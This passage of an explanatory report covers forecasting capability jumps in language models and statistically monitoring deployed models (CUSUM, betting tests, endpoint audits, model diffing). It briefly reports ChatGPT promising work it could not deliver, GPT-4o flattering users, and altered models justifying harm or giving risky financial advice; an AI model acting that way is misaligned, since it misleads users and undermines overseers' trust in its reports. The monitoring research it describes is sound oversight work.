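Snell and colleagues used copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training to locate the threshold to within 0.1 nats on all four tasks they tried. They then left out the later copies to see how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU it worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model needed, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 3.9 times less. On two other language tasks the lead was only 2.3 and 1.9 times. A fourfold lead is about one testing interval under Anthropic's original policy, enough to prepare for the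 next test but not for several generations of models. Snell and colleagues also forecast that Meta's Llama 2 would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but nobody could check this because the largest Llama 2 had 70 billion.

All of these methods require someone to choose the task first, so they could not have warned OpenAI about sycophancy in April 2025.

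### Jumps that survive a finer measure

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found some jumps that remained under a continuous score, which the measurement argument does not explain. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same data and compared them by pre-training loss instead of size. On eight of twelve datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each), models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all followed the same curve.

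Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the exam questions with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the flat stretch remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but not by enough to show that the models could identify correct answers. A model that puts full confidence in one of four options at random gets an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to give each option 25% instead, its score falls to 0.75, which is still no better than chance. None of the models did better than 0.75 before the threshold. This weakens the LaMDA result, because a smooth fall in the Brier score may only mean that a model has become less confident in its guesses.

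Du and colleagues found that performance climbed gradually once the loss passed 2.2, which is more a bend than a jump. Wu and Lo's results also suggest that part of the flat stretch may come from averaging over easy and hard questions. But their continuous score removed the sharp rise on only one of the three tasks they examined most closely, a set of questions in Persian, and left it in place on MMLU and arithmetic. Snell and colleagues also saw a threshold on MMLU when they used the probability of the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in a small model. Changing the score evidently removes some jumps but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the question as contested.

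How often a trend holds at all matters more for forecasting. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which other researchers had compared models of different scale. Only 18 of them (39%) improved along a predictable line as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, was too noisy, showed no trend, or rose in an S-curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

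Small changes in the set-up could also change the shape of the trend. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave a clean line in one research group's experiments and an irregular curve in another's. The two set-ups differed in the number of answer options, among other things. Lourie and colleagues measured how well a simple formula fits, so a better method, such as Slice-and-Sandwich, might forecast performance on some of the 28 irregular tasks. But a developer cannot assume that a given task will follow a predictable trend.

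### Smooth indices and revised trends

Broad averages look much more regular than single tests. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The best score on a single test, ARC-AGI-3, went from under 1% to over 60% in six months of 2026.

An index can rise steadily while the score on a single benchmark jumps. Suppose the score follows the S-curve 1/(1 + e^(−(x − d)/3)), where x is the index and d is the difficulty of the benchmark on the same scale. If the index rises steadily over a year from 7.5 points below d to 7.5 above it, the score climbs from 8% to 92%, so someone who watches only this benchmark sees nearly the whole rise within that year. They can't use the index to predict which benchmark will jump next unless they know that benchmark's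 difficulty, which researchers can estimate only after some models have begun to succeed on it.

Even when a capability grows steadily, a forecast can be wrong because it misjudges the growth rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how fast their ability to carry out cyberattacks was growing, and the next models exceeded the estimates. Such errors compound. If a forecaster expects the length of the tasks that models can complete to double every eight months, but it doubles every four, the forecast after a year is a 2.8-fold increase and the actual increase is eightfold. A safety team can therefore fall far behind without any sudden jump, so it should compare each new model with the forecast and revise the trend promptly.

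### What users experience and what a monitor should record

Someone who needs a whole task done still experiences a sudden change, even if the underlying quantity changed gradually. An accountant who gives an AI system a 50-step reconciliation gets a usable result about once in 200 attempts if each step succeeds 90% of the time, and about three times in five if each step succeeds 99% of the time. She does the work herself at 90%, but somewhere before 99% she and others with similar work start to delegate it, so the way people use the system changes along with what it can do.

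Several researchers on both sides accept some version of this. Hu and colleagues reject substitute scores because those scores don't explain the sudden rise in the result people care about, and Snell and colleagues make a similar point about policy. Havlík argues that the dispute is partly about what a score means for mastery of the task, not only its mathematical form. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure depends on human preferences, and know of no study on whether people's own judgements of a model have a threshold.

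An update can also make results worse. If it lowers the success rate per step from 99% to 97%, the accountant's chance of a usable result drops from 60.5% to 22%. The engineer who made the update may consider a loss of two percentage points minor.

A monitor should therefore record both finished tasks and individual steps. Suppose it runs 20 tasks of 50 steps each day. After the update, finished tasks fall from about 12 to 4 and failed steps rise from about 10 to 30, so the damage is visible in either count. But if a weak system's success rate per step improves from 90% to 93%, the most likely number of finished tasks is still zero. Failed steps fall from about 100 to 70, roughly three times the usual variation, so the step count gives earlier warning. The monitor still needs to count finished tasks because the formula p^L assumes independent errors, and a system that learns to correct its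 own mistakes can finish far more tasks than the formula predicts.

For tasks that a system never seems to complete, the monitor should sample repeatedly and record the numbers of attempts and successes. A success rate of 0.5% is useless to the accountant, but someone who can try 200 times and recognise a correct result has nearly a two-in-three chance of getting at least one. For multiple-choice questions, the probability the system assigns to the correct option is more informative than whether its answer is right, provided the monitor compares that probability with chance. The monitor should also track easy and hard questions separately, since opposite changes in the two can cancel out in the average.

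Finally, the monitor should store the raw outputs with the prompt, answer options and other settings. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore GPT-3's arithmetic because they could query the models. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three of the other models with reported jumps, and those models' outputs were not published, so they could not test whether those jumps came from the score.

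## The case for testing the served model continuously

A monitor that records finished tasks, failed steps and raw outputs still needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Failure counts go up and down from day to day even when nothing has changed. An operator who reacts to every bad day will soon stop taking alarms seriously, and one who waits for overwhelming evidence leaves users with a faulty model for longer. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart introduced control charts to tell ordinary fluctuation in a factory's output from a real change. Some engineers now use methods from this tradition to monitor deployed models. The operator picks a property, records its baseline and keeps measuring it while the model is in service, without having to forecast when a change will come.

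### The cumulative-sum test

In 1954, E. S. Page refined this work with the *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence from one observation to the next. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a version for hospitals, in which each patient either has a bad outcome or doesn't. Graded conversations with a chatbot have the same form. Suppose a *judge model*, a language model that grades the outputs of another, normally fails 1% of conversations, and the operator wants to know if that rate doubles to 2%. The test works like this:

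1. Give each conversation a score, the *log-likelihood ratio*. This is the logarithm of how probable the result is at a failure rate of 2%, divided by how probable it is at 1%. A failure scores ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693, and a pass scores ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102.
2. Add the score to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a fixed level, h.

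It takes about 68 passes to offset the effect of one failure on the sum. At the normal failure rate of 1%, the scores average −0.0031, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At a failure rate of 2%, they average +0.0039, so the sum climbs.

The reset keeps a long good record from hiding a new problem. Without it, 100,000 normal conversations would lower the sum to about −312. If the failure rate then doubled, it would take some 80,000 more conversations just to return the sum to zero.

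Raising the alarm level, h, makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. The false-alarm interval, the average number of conversations between alarms when nothing has changed, is at least e^h. Setting h to ln(100,000), or about 11.5, therefore makes the interval at least 100,000. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) approximates the delay as the logarithm of the interval divided by the average score after the change. Here that is 11.5/0.0039, or about 2,900 conversations. About 59 of those conversations would be failures, compared with about 29 if nothing had changed.

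Because h grows only with the logarithm of the interval, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Lengthening the interval tenfold, to a million conversations, raises h to 13.8 and the delay by only 20%, to about 3,500. However, *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so even if that time averages 100,000 conversations, there is about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000.

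The e^h guarantee also greatly understates the interval between false alarms. In this example, when h is 11.5, the guarantee is about 100,000 conversations, but a standard approximation gives a true interval of around 30 million. An operator who chose h by simulation could lower it to about 6, keep an interval of roughly 100,000, and detect the doubling after about 1,300 conversations.

No test gives the shortest delay for every possible change point. The statistician Gary Lorden proposed judging tests by their worst-case average delay instead, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. CUSUM is exactly optimal by that criterion, a result that *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) credits to Moustakides (1986).

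The result assumes that the operator knows the failure rate before and after the change. If the rate jumps to 10%, the test designed for 2% takes about 190 conversations to react, while one designed for 10% would take 80. If the rate rises only to 1.3%, the sum still drifts downwards and the test will probably take a very long time to detect the change. The operator has to decide in advance what size of change matters.

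### Rare failures and imperfect judges

Some of the most serious failures are far rarer than 1%. Suppose a failure normally occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000 and its rate doubles. With a false-alarm interval of 100 million conversations, h is 18.4 and the delay is about 4.8 million conversations, during which roughly 95 people experience the failure. A provider with hundreds of millions of users reaches that number of conversations quickly, but a small company might not reach it for years.

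A large provider can afford to grade them all. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts the price of grading a short item at $0.00156 with a strong judge model and $0.000195 with a cheap one, so 4.8 million gradings would cost roughly $7,500 or $900.

The judge's mistakes are a bigger obstacle. Suppose it catches every real failure but wrongly fails 1% of good conversations. The observed failure rate then rises only from about 1.001% to 1.002%, and the same calculation gives a delay of about 3.7 billion conversations. To detect rare failures, the operator needs a judge that almost never fails a good conversation, or people to check the conversations it flags.

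Operators also can't always name the failure in advance. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools). The researchers fitted their monitors only to healthy episodes, so they needed no examples of failure, and then summed how surprising later behaviour was relative to those episodes. This widens the range of changes a monitor can detect, but an agent that finds a better way to do its work may also look surprising.

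### Betting against the baseline

Many teams rerun an ordinary significance test every time new data comes in, instead of using a sequential test. This produces many more false alarms than they expect. A team that runs one independent test a day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if a team repeats it without end. When Li reran such a test at every new observation, it gave a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing ever changed. On streams that did change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

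*Testing by betting* avoids this. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the baseline at odds that are fair if the baseline still holds. In the earlier example, each failure multiplies the wealth by 0.02/0.01 = 2, and each pass multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the failure rate is still 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the bettor gains nothing on average.

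If the baseline holds, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by a result called Ville's inequality. An operator can check the wealth after every conversation, stop when it reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the rate is 2% from the start, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 770 conversations.

Statisticians call such a wealth record an *e-process*. In this example, its logarithm is the CUSUM sum without the reset. E-processes also work when the operator doesn't know the full distribution of the data, which is why *E-detectors* (2022) calls them generalisations of likelihood ratios. Suppose a judge model gives each answer a quality score between 0 and 1, and the normal average is 0.8. The bettor can multiply the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × (0.8 − score), so a score of 0.4 raises it by 20% and a perfect score lowers it by 10%. As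 long as the average score stays at 0.8 or above, the wealth can't grow on average, whatever the distribution of the scores.

A bettor who starts on the day of release may have lost nearly everything by the time the model changes. An *e-detector* avoids this by starting a new bet at every observation. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) explains that adding up the bets gives one kind of detector, and keeping only the largest gives a counterpart of CUSUM. If the size of the change is unknown, an operator can mix detectors tuned to different sizes, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes.

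Because it restarts, an e-detector will eventually raise a false alarm, and the operator can control only the average time until it does, as with CUSUM. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors were the first methods that provably control this average for many problems where the distribution is unknown. An operator who wants a small risk of *ever* raising a false alarm has to accept a detection delay that typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

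*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to detect changes in a chatbot's behaviour. In each round, the original model and the current one answer the same prompt, and a separate program rates both answers from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier rounds, bets on how the two ratings will differ.

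The researchers fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered copies of each. The test often needed only hundreds of prompts, and it detected even the copies closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It raised false alarms on unchanged models less than 5% of the time.

Richter and colleagues also added a tolerance, ε, for changes too small to matter. The test divides the wealth by e^ε after each prompt, so at ε = 0.01 the bettor loses about 1% per prompt unless the two models differ by more than the tolerance. This is useful for a company that updates its model every few weeks and expects some change. Someone still has to decide how much extra toxicity is acceptable and translate that into a value of ε.

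### When conversations depend on one another

CUSUM calculations assume that conversations are independent of each other. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that real use rarely fits this assumption. Users adapt to earlier replies, tools feed their results into later steps, and the mix of users and topics shifts.

Suppose failures still make up 1% of conversations but come in runs of ten, because one user keeps repeating a request that the model handles badly. Each run adds 6.9 to the CUSUM, so two runs within about 230 conversations of each other push it past the alarm threshold of 11.5. If runs start at random, once per 1,000 conversations on average, the monitor will raise a false alarm every few thousand conversations, although the nominal interval between false alarms was at least 100,000.

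The betting guarantee can hold under some kinds of dependence, as long as the expected multiplier is at most 1 *given everything that has happened so far*. In the example it is higher, because after the first failure in a run the next one is nearly certain, and each failure doubles the bettor's wealth. Operators can reduce the problem by counting each user once, or by grading a small random sample from a large pool, which will rarely contain two conversations from the same run. Neither step helps much if a news event sends thousands of different people to the chatbot with the same question.

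### When the judge changes

The judge model can also change. It is often a commercial model behind an endpoint, and its provider may update it without telling the team that uses it. A score can then fall because the product got worse or because the judge became stricter.

To tell these apart, Li has the current judge regularly score a fixed set of items that people have already scored, called *anchors*. Because the anchors never change, any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from a change in the judge. One betting process monitors the product and another monitors this gap. If the second raises an alarm before the first or soon after it, Li concludes that the judge changed.

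Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another as the judge, and the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. But if the product gets worse at about the same time as the judge changes, the rule will identify only the judge as the cause, and the team may dismiss a real fault.

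In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, at any of the budgets tested, but separate monitors for each topic did. Separate monitors need a higher alarm level, h, because more monitors mean more chances of a false alarm. This adds little delay, since the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of topics. With 100 topics, h rises by ln(100), or about 4.6.

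### GPT-4 in 2023, and what counts as getting worse

People outside a company can't grade its users' conversations, but they can send its model their own prompts and compare the answers over time. An early attempt drew wide attention in the summer of 2023, when many users suspected that GPT-4 had deteriorated. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test in the first edition, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4 did far worse in June than in March.

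In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers tested were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, readers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. A model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, which developers rarely repeat. Later fine-tuning is cheaper and can change which abilities the model displays. They made a similar point about the coding test, which failed the June version for adding text around its code and did not check whether the code itself was correct.

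Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version labeled nearly every number composite. The March score seems too high for a model that always answers "prime", but the two sets of composites were different. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. A model that detects small factors and otherwise answers "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' set and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

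The revised results also suggest why the March version outscored the June version. When prompted to reason step by step, the March version did so, with answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version just replied yes or no. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its advantage came from writing out its reasoning.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that this doesn't establish a lost ability. But a model that stops reasoning before it answers has changed qualitatively, and they acknowledged that such a change can break a customer's product just as a lost ability would. In July 2023, OpenAI conceded that performance on some tasks might have got worse even though most metrics had improved (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Scientific American).

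The study compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled with different dates, so it could not show whether a model changes while its label stays the same. Testing for that requires running repeated tests on a single endpoint.

### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) aims to detect any change in what an endpoint writes without grading its answers. The authors collected several completions of the same prompts from the endpoint and from a reference, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same model. The reference can be a copy of an open model that the auditor runs, or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

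The test compares two completions by counting the positions where they have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two completions from the reference match in 12 of 50 positions, two from the endpoint match in 20, and a reference completion and an endpoint completion match in 13. The distance between the two sets is 12 + 20 − 2 × 13 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To see whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle the completions between the two sets many times and recompute the distance after each shuffle.

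With 25 prompts and ten completions of each, the test caught a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations included storing the model's weights at lower precision, which providers do to save money, and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test was much less likely to detect the smallest reduction in precision. When a model had been fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

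In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that nine companies used to serve Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of the Together AI endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang, a coauthor, co-founded that company, and they state that no provider saw the results before publication.

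*DiFR* (2025) contrasts this test with one that measures how probable the endpoint's words are under a reference copy of the model. That method needs only one completion per prompt from the endpoint, but it also needs the copy's probabilities and typically 100 completions per prompt from the copy. An outsider can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-4o.

### Tracking log probabilities

At a dollar per audit, checking hundreds of endpoints every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) describes a much cheaper method. Some endpoints return the next token along with the *log probabilities* of the most likely tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns them. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records these log probabilities.

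The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches and the rest of the batch affects the arithmetic. The researchers therefore average over repeated requests. For two sets of requests, their statistic is

S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|,

where n is the number of tokens seen, and a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in each set. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0 on Monday and −0.6, −1.3 and −3.2 on Tuesday, S is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2. Shuffling requests between the two sets again shows how large S would be by chance.

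One letter is enough because most changes to a model affect all of its weights, and therefore its response to "x". The researchers made 290 altered copies of five small open models, some only slightly different from the originals. S was larger for an altered copy than for an unaltered one about 91.5% of the time. The corresponding figures were 87.8% for a test using algebra questions and 67.0% for model equality testing. The new method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, though it did worse with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for model equality testing.

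The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 requests with the next, and flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. An S of 1 means token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule ignores small changes. It still flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. All but three were in open models, whose users might have expected the provider to keep serving the published version.

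In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about suspected changes detected by then. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed, although a rule this strict should produce few false alarms.

The study flagged no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of them, the endpoint for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, later seemed to change between May and June 2026 in the experiment on AI agents that adapt themselves to feedback. An hourly record from those weeks would have been much better evidence of whether it changed than sixteen runs of that experiment.

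Comparing each day's test results with the previous day's quickly flags a model swap, but it can miss a gradual change. If a provider made many small updates over two months, the results might never change enough from one day to the next to trigger an alarm. An auditor can guard against this by also comparing each day's results with a fixed baseline from the first week.

The method also depends on providers' cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider could also recognise the letter "x" and return stored answers. During the study, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which made the one-token check impossible there.

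### Prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same team, presents a method that needs only the text of the reply. The temperature (the amount of randomness in the choice of tokens) is set to zero, so the model should always pick the most likely token. For a few prompts, called *border inputs*, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the arithmetic determine which one the model picks, so the same request sometimes produces one reply and sometimes the other. Even a very small change to the model tends to break the tie, and after that the reply is always the same.

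The auditor finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one distinct reply. The auditor records about 50 replies to each as a baseline, then sends five border inputs three times each per check. If each input has two equally likely reply tokens, an unchanged model will give three identical replies to a given border input 25% of the time, but to all five only about 0.1% of the time.

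On altered copies of open models, this method was nearly as accurate as log-probability tracking. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $67 for the closest text-only alternative, which was slightly less accurate. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they tested.

In a 23-day trial that checked 53 endpoints once a day, the researchers identified eight lasting changes. Public records confirmed only one of them, showing that the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter model on 29 January 2026. The log-probability study had no such confirmation. To rule out brief disturbances, the researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so detection would take at least that long in practice.

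### What an alarm leaves open

These audits show that something changed but reveal little about what changed or how much it matters. A single step of fine-tuning, which no user would notice, can trigger an alarm, and so can a move to different computer chips. One of the 37 suspected changes probably came from a superficial change in how the endpoint divided text into tokens. The size of the difference is also a poor guide to its practical effect. When Gao and colleagues compared distances between versions of Llama with differences in their scores on programming problems, distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in score differences.

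The audits would also have helped OpenAI little in April 2025, because the company knew it had replaced GPT-4o but lacked a measure of flattery. Outside audits are most useful to customers, researchers and regulators, who often don't know when a provider has changed a model. Providers can also use them to catch accidental changes, such as a server that loads the wrong version.

Tests with fixed prompts also miss changes in how people use a model. A CUSUM test on graded live conversations can detect the resulting harm, but it can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in its use. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe the same difficulty in hospitals, where a prediction model's accuracy can fall because different patients arrive or because the relation between symptoms and disease has changed. They also warn that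 outcomes such as death may not be known until long after the prediction. Similarly, a chatbot user may act on bad advice and find out only months later that it was bad, long after the judge model has passed the conversation.

An operator can narrow down the cause of a change by testing on both fixed prompts and live conversations. If failures rise in live conversations while the answers to fixed prompts stay the same, people are probably using the model differently. If both change on the same day, the model is the likelier cause, and the operator can go back to the previous version while investigating. Early-warning signals, which are statistics that might move before the failure rate does, could give the operator more time. But a test on live conversations covers only the failures the judge was set up to look for, and finding other changes requires reading the conversations.

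## The case for reading real use to find changes nobody named

A company that grades its chatbot's conversations only for flattery won't notice if the chatbot starts promising work it can't do. OpenAI found ChatGPT doing this. One user waited several hours for something ChatGPT kept promising to deliver, before it admitted it couldn't. Few people would have thought to test for that. Supporters of open-ended reading therefore want monitors to check how this month's conversations differ from last month's, as well as whether a known fault has become more common.

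*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as a trade-off between speed and coverage. A narrow measure, such as the share of replies that praise the user, quickly detects the change its designer expected but may miss all others. A broad measure, such as the overall distance between this week's text and last week's, covers more kinds of change but takes longer to detect any of them.

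### How the procedure works

A language model reads samples from two periods and suggests differences, and the operator then tests the suggestions on other conversations. Suppose an operator wants to know how April's conversations differ from March's:

1. Draw 2,000 conversations at random from each month and set half of each aside.
2. Show a judge model about 20 of the remaining conversations from each month and ask how the two groups differ. Each answer should be a statement that is true or false of a single conversation, such as "the reply praises the user's idea". Repeat with other conversations until there are 200 statements.
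3. Give a judge model the 2,000 conversations set aside, in random order and without dates, and have it mark where each statement is true.
4. For each statement, compare the two months and calculate how often chance alone would produce so large a difference (the p-value).
5. Correct for the number of statements tested.
6. Turn the surviving statements into fixed measures and track them from then on, for example with a CUSUM test.

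The test needs fresh conversations because small samples can differ by chance. For example, cooking might come up in six of 20 conversations from April but only one of 20 from March. A judge asked to find differences will pick out chance differences like this, and testing the same 40 conversations would seem to confirm that the difference is real (p = 0.046, one-sided). Leaving out the dates keeps the expected difference from biasing the judge's marks.

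Correcting for the number of tests matters just as much. If the two months do not differ on any of the 200 statements, testing each at the 5% level still produces about ten false findings. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by 200 and accepts only p-values up to 0.00025. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth with 0.05 × k/200, and accepts everything up to the last one that passes. The threshold for the tenth-smallest, for instance, is 0.0025. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the accepted findings are false. Suppose 20 of the 200 statements describe real and obvious differences. Uncorrected tests would give about 29 findings, nine of them false, and Benjamini–Hochberg would give about 21, one of them false.

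Correcting for multiple tests makes small changes harder to detect. With 1,000 test conversations a month, a rise in praise from 4% to 8% of replies has a p-value of about 0.00016 and passes the corrected threshold. A rise from 4% to 6% has a p-value of about 0.04 and almost certainly fails, so an operator needs about 4,000 conversations a month to detect it. More data is affordable, since checking 200 statements on 2,000 conversations takes 400,000 gradings, which cost about $80 at the price Li gives for a cheap judge and short items.

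### Describing differences in words

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) tested an early version of the method using GPT-3. The researchers showed the model five texts from each of two collections and had it complete a sentence about how the collections differ. They gathered 60 proposals this way, used a second model to check each one on 400 random pairs of texts, and kept the best five. They tried this on 54 pairs of collections whose differences people had already described. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 came close to the human description 7% of the time without special training or the checking step, and 61% of the time with both. The 175-billion-parameter version, also with both, reached 76%.

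Two collections of text usually differ in many ways that don't matter to the reader. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore told the model what the reader wanted to learn. In one kind of test, the first collection was mostly in English and about sports, the second was mostly in French and about art, and the reader asked only about topic. Stating the goal made the system correct 12% more often on such tests, and it produced relevant proposals 31% more often on real problems. But a stated goal narrows the search, so an operator who asks about honesty may never learn of a change in tone.

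*VibeCheck* (2024) applies the approach to pairs of language models and calls the differences "vibes". It scores the ten most distinctive vibes on held-out prompts, checking whether graders agree on when a vibe is present, whether the vibe predicts which model wrote a reply, and whether it predicts which reply people preferred. With GPT-4o, the last check could have shown OpenAI which traits won users' approval.

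### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

April's conversations may differ from March's because the users changed, even if the model didn't. An auditor can rule this out by sending the same prompts to both versions of the model. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) did this with three collections of prompts grouped by topic. For each group, one model read about 20 pairs of replies and proposed a description of how they differed. A second model then scored held-out replies against that description, with the version labels hidden, and the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate.

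In a trial, researchers instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and ran the comparison four times for each. The comparison recovered the persona in all 144 runs, but on average only 65% of the prompt groups revealed it. An auditor using only one group of prompts could easily have missed it.

Pope and colleagues then compared three open models with altered versions, testing 200 proposals for each pair. For one pair, they edited ten facts in a Llama model. A yes-or-no questionnaire about the model's character showed almost no change. In longer replies, however, the edited model kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because of the edits, one of which involved Albania's capital. It also justified harm or deception more readily.

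In another case, developers trained a Llama model to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 proposals from prompts about personality and values passed the test, whereas about seven would have passed uncorrected tests by chance. When the prompts were sentences to complete, about ten of 50 proposals passed. According to these, the altered model more often left a sentence unfinished or got its facts wrong. Each proposal cost about $0.09, so a full comparison cost around $18. Pope and colleagues caution that the method examines typical replies and may miss rare failures, and that it suits audits after the fact better than live monitoring.

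The approach also works on commercial models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 prompts from real users to the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and to a newer preview. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's. Mathematical notation rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Kempf and colleagues describe these changes as previously undocumented.

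Changes in formatting are easy to find because they show up in so many replies. Kempf and colleagues compared a small model with a copy trained, using other researchers' methods, to give risky financial advice. They found the harmful advice, but it was relevant to only 3.4% of the test prompts. An operator who sorted findings by frequency would rank it far below formatting changes such as tables.

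They also tried a model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Both of their methods found that its replies were shorter and less detailed, a real side effect of the training, but neither detected the assumption. Few of the prompts gave the model an occasion to reveal it. Comparing the models' internal activity might have exposed it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents such a comparison as a first step in looking for "unknown unknowns", which researchers must then validate by other means. The comparison requires the models' weights, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial system.

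### Betting on a stream of text

Comparing two months means waiting until the second is over. Zhou and colleagues monitor a stream of text as it arrives, using e-detectors. The statistical guarantee allows the bettor to keep changing its mind about what has changed, provided it places each bet before seeing the next text. One version works like this:

1. A language model extracts key phrases from the texts so far. A program estimates when the phrases changed, and the model proposes yes-or-no questions that separate the earlier texts from the later ones.
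2. A simple classifier combines the answers into a score that should be higher after the change.
3. When the next text arrives, the detector takes its score and subtracts the average score of 30 saved texts from before the change. The result is the return, r.
4. The detector's wealth goes from M to (1 + M)(1 + 0.5r), where the added 1 is the stake of a new bet. It raises an alarm when M reaches a fixed level, such as 300.

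With a large enough set of saved texts, an alarm level of 300 gives an average of at least about 300 texts between false alarms. In simulations, 30 saved texts were enough.

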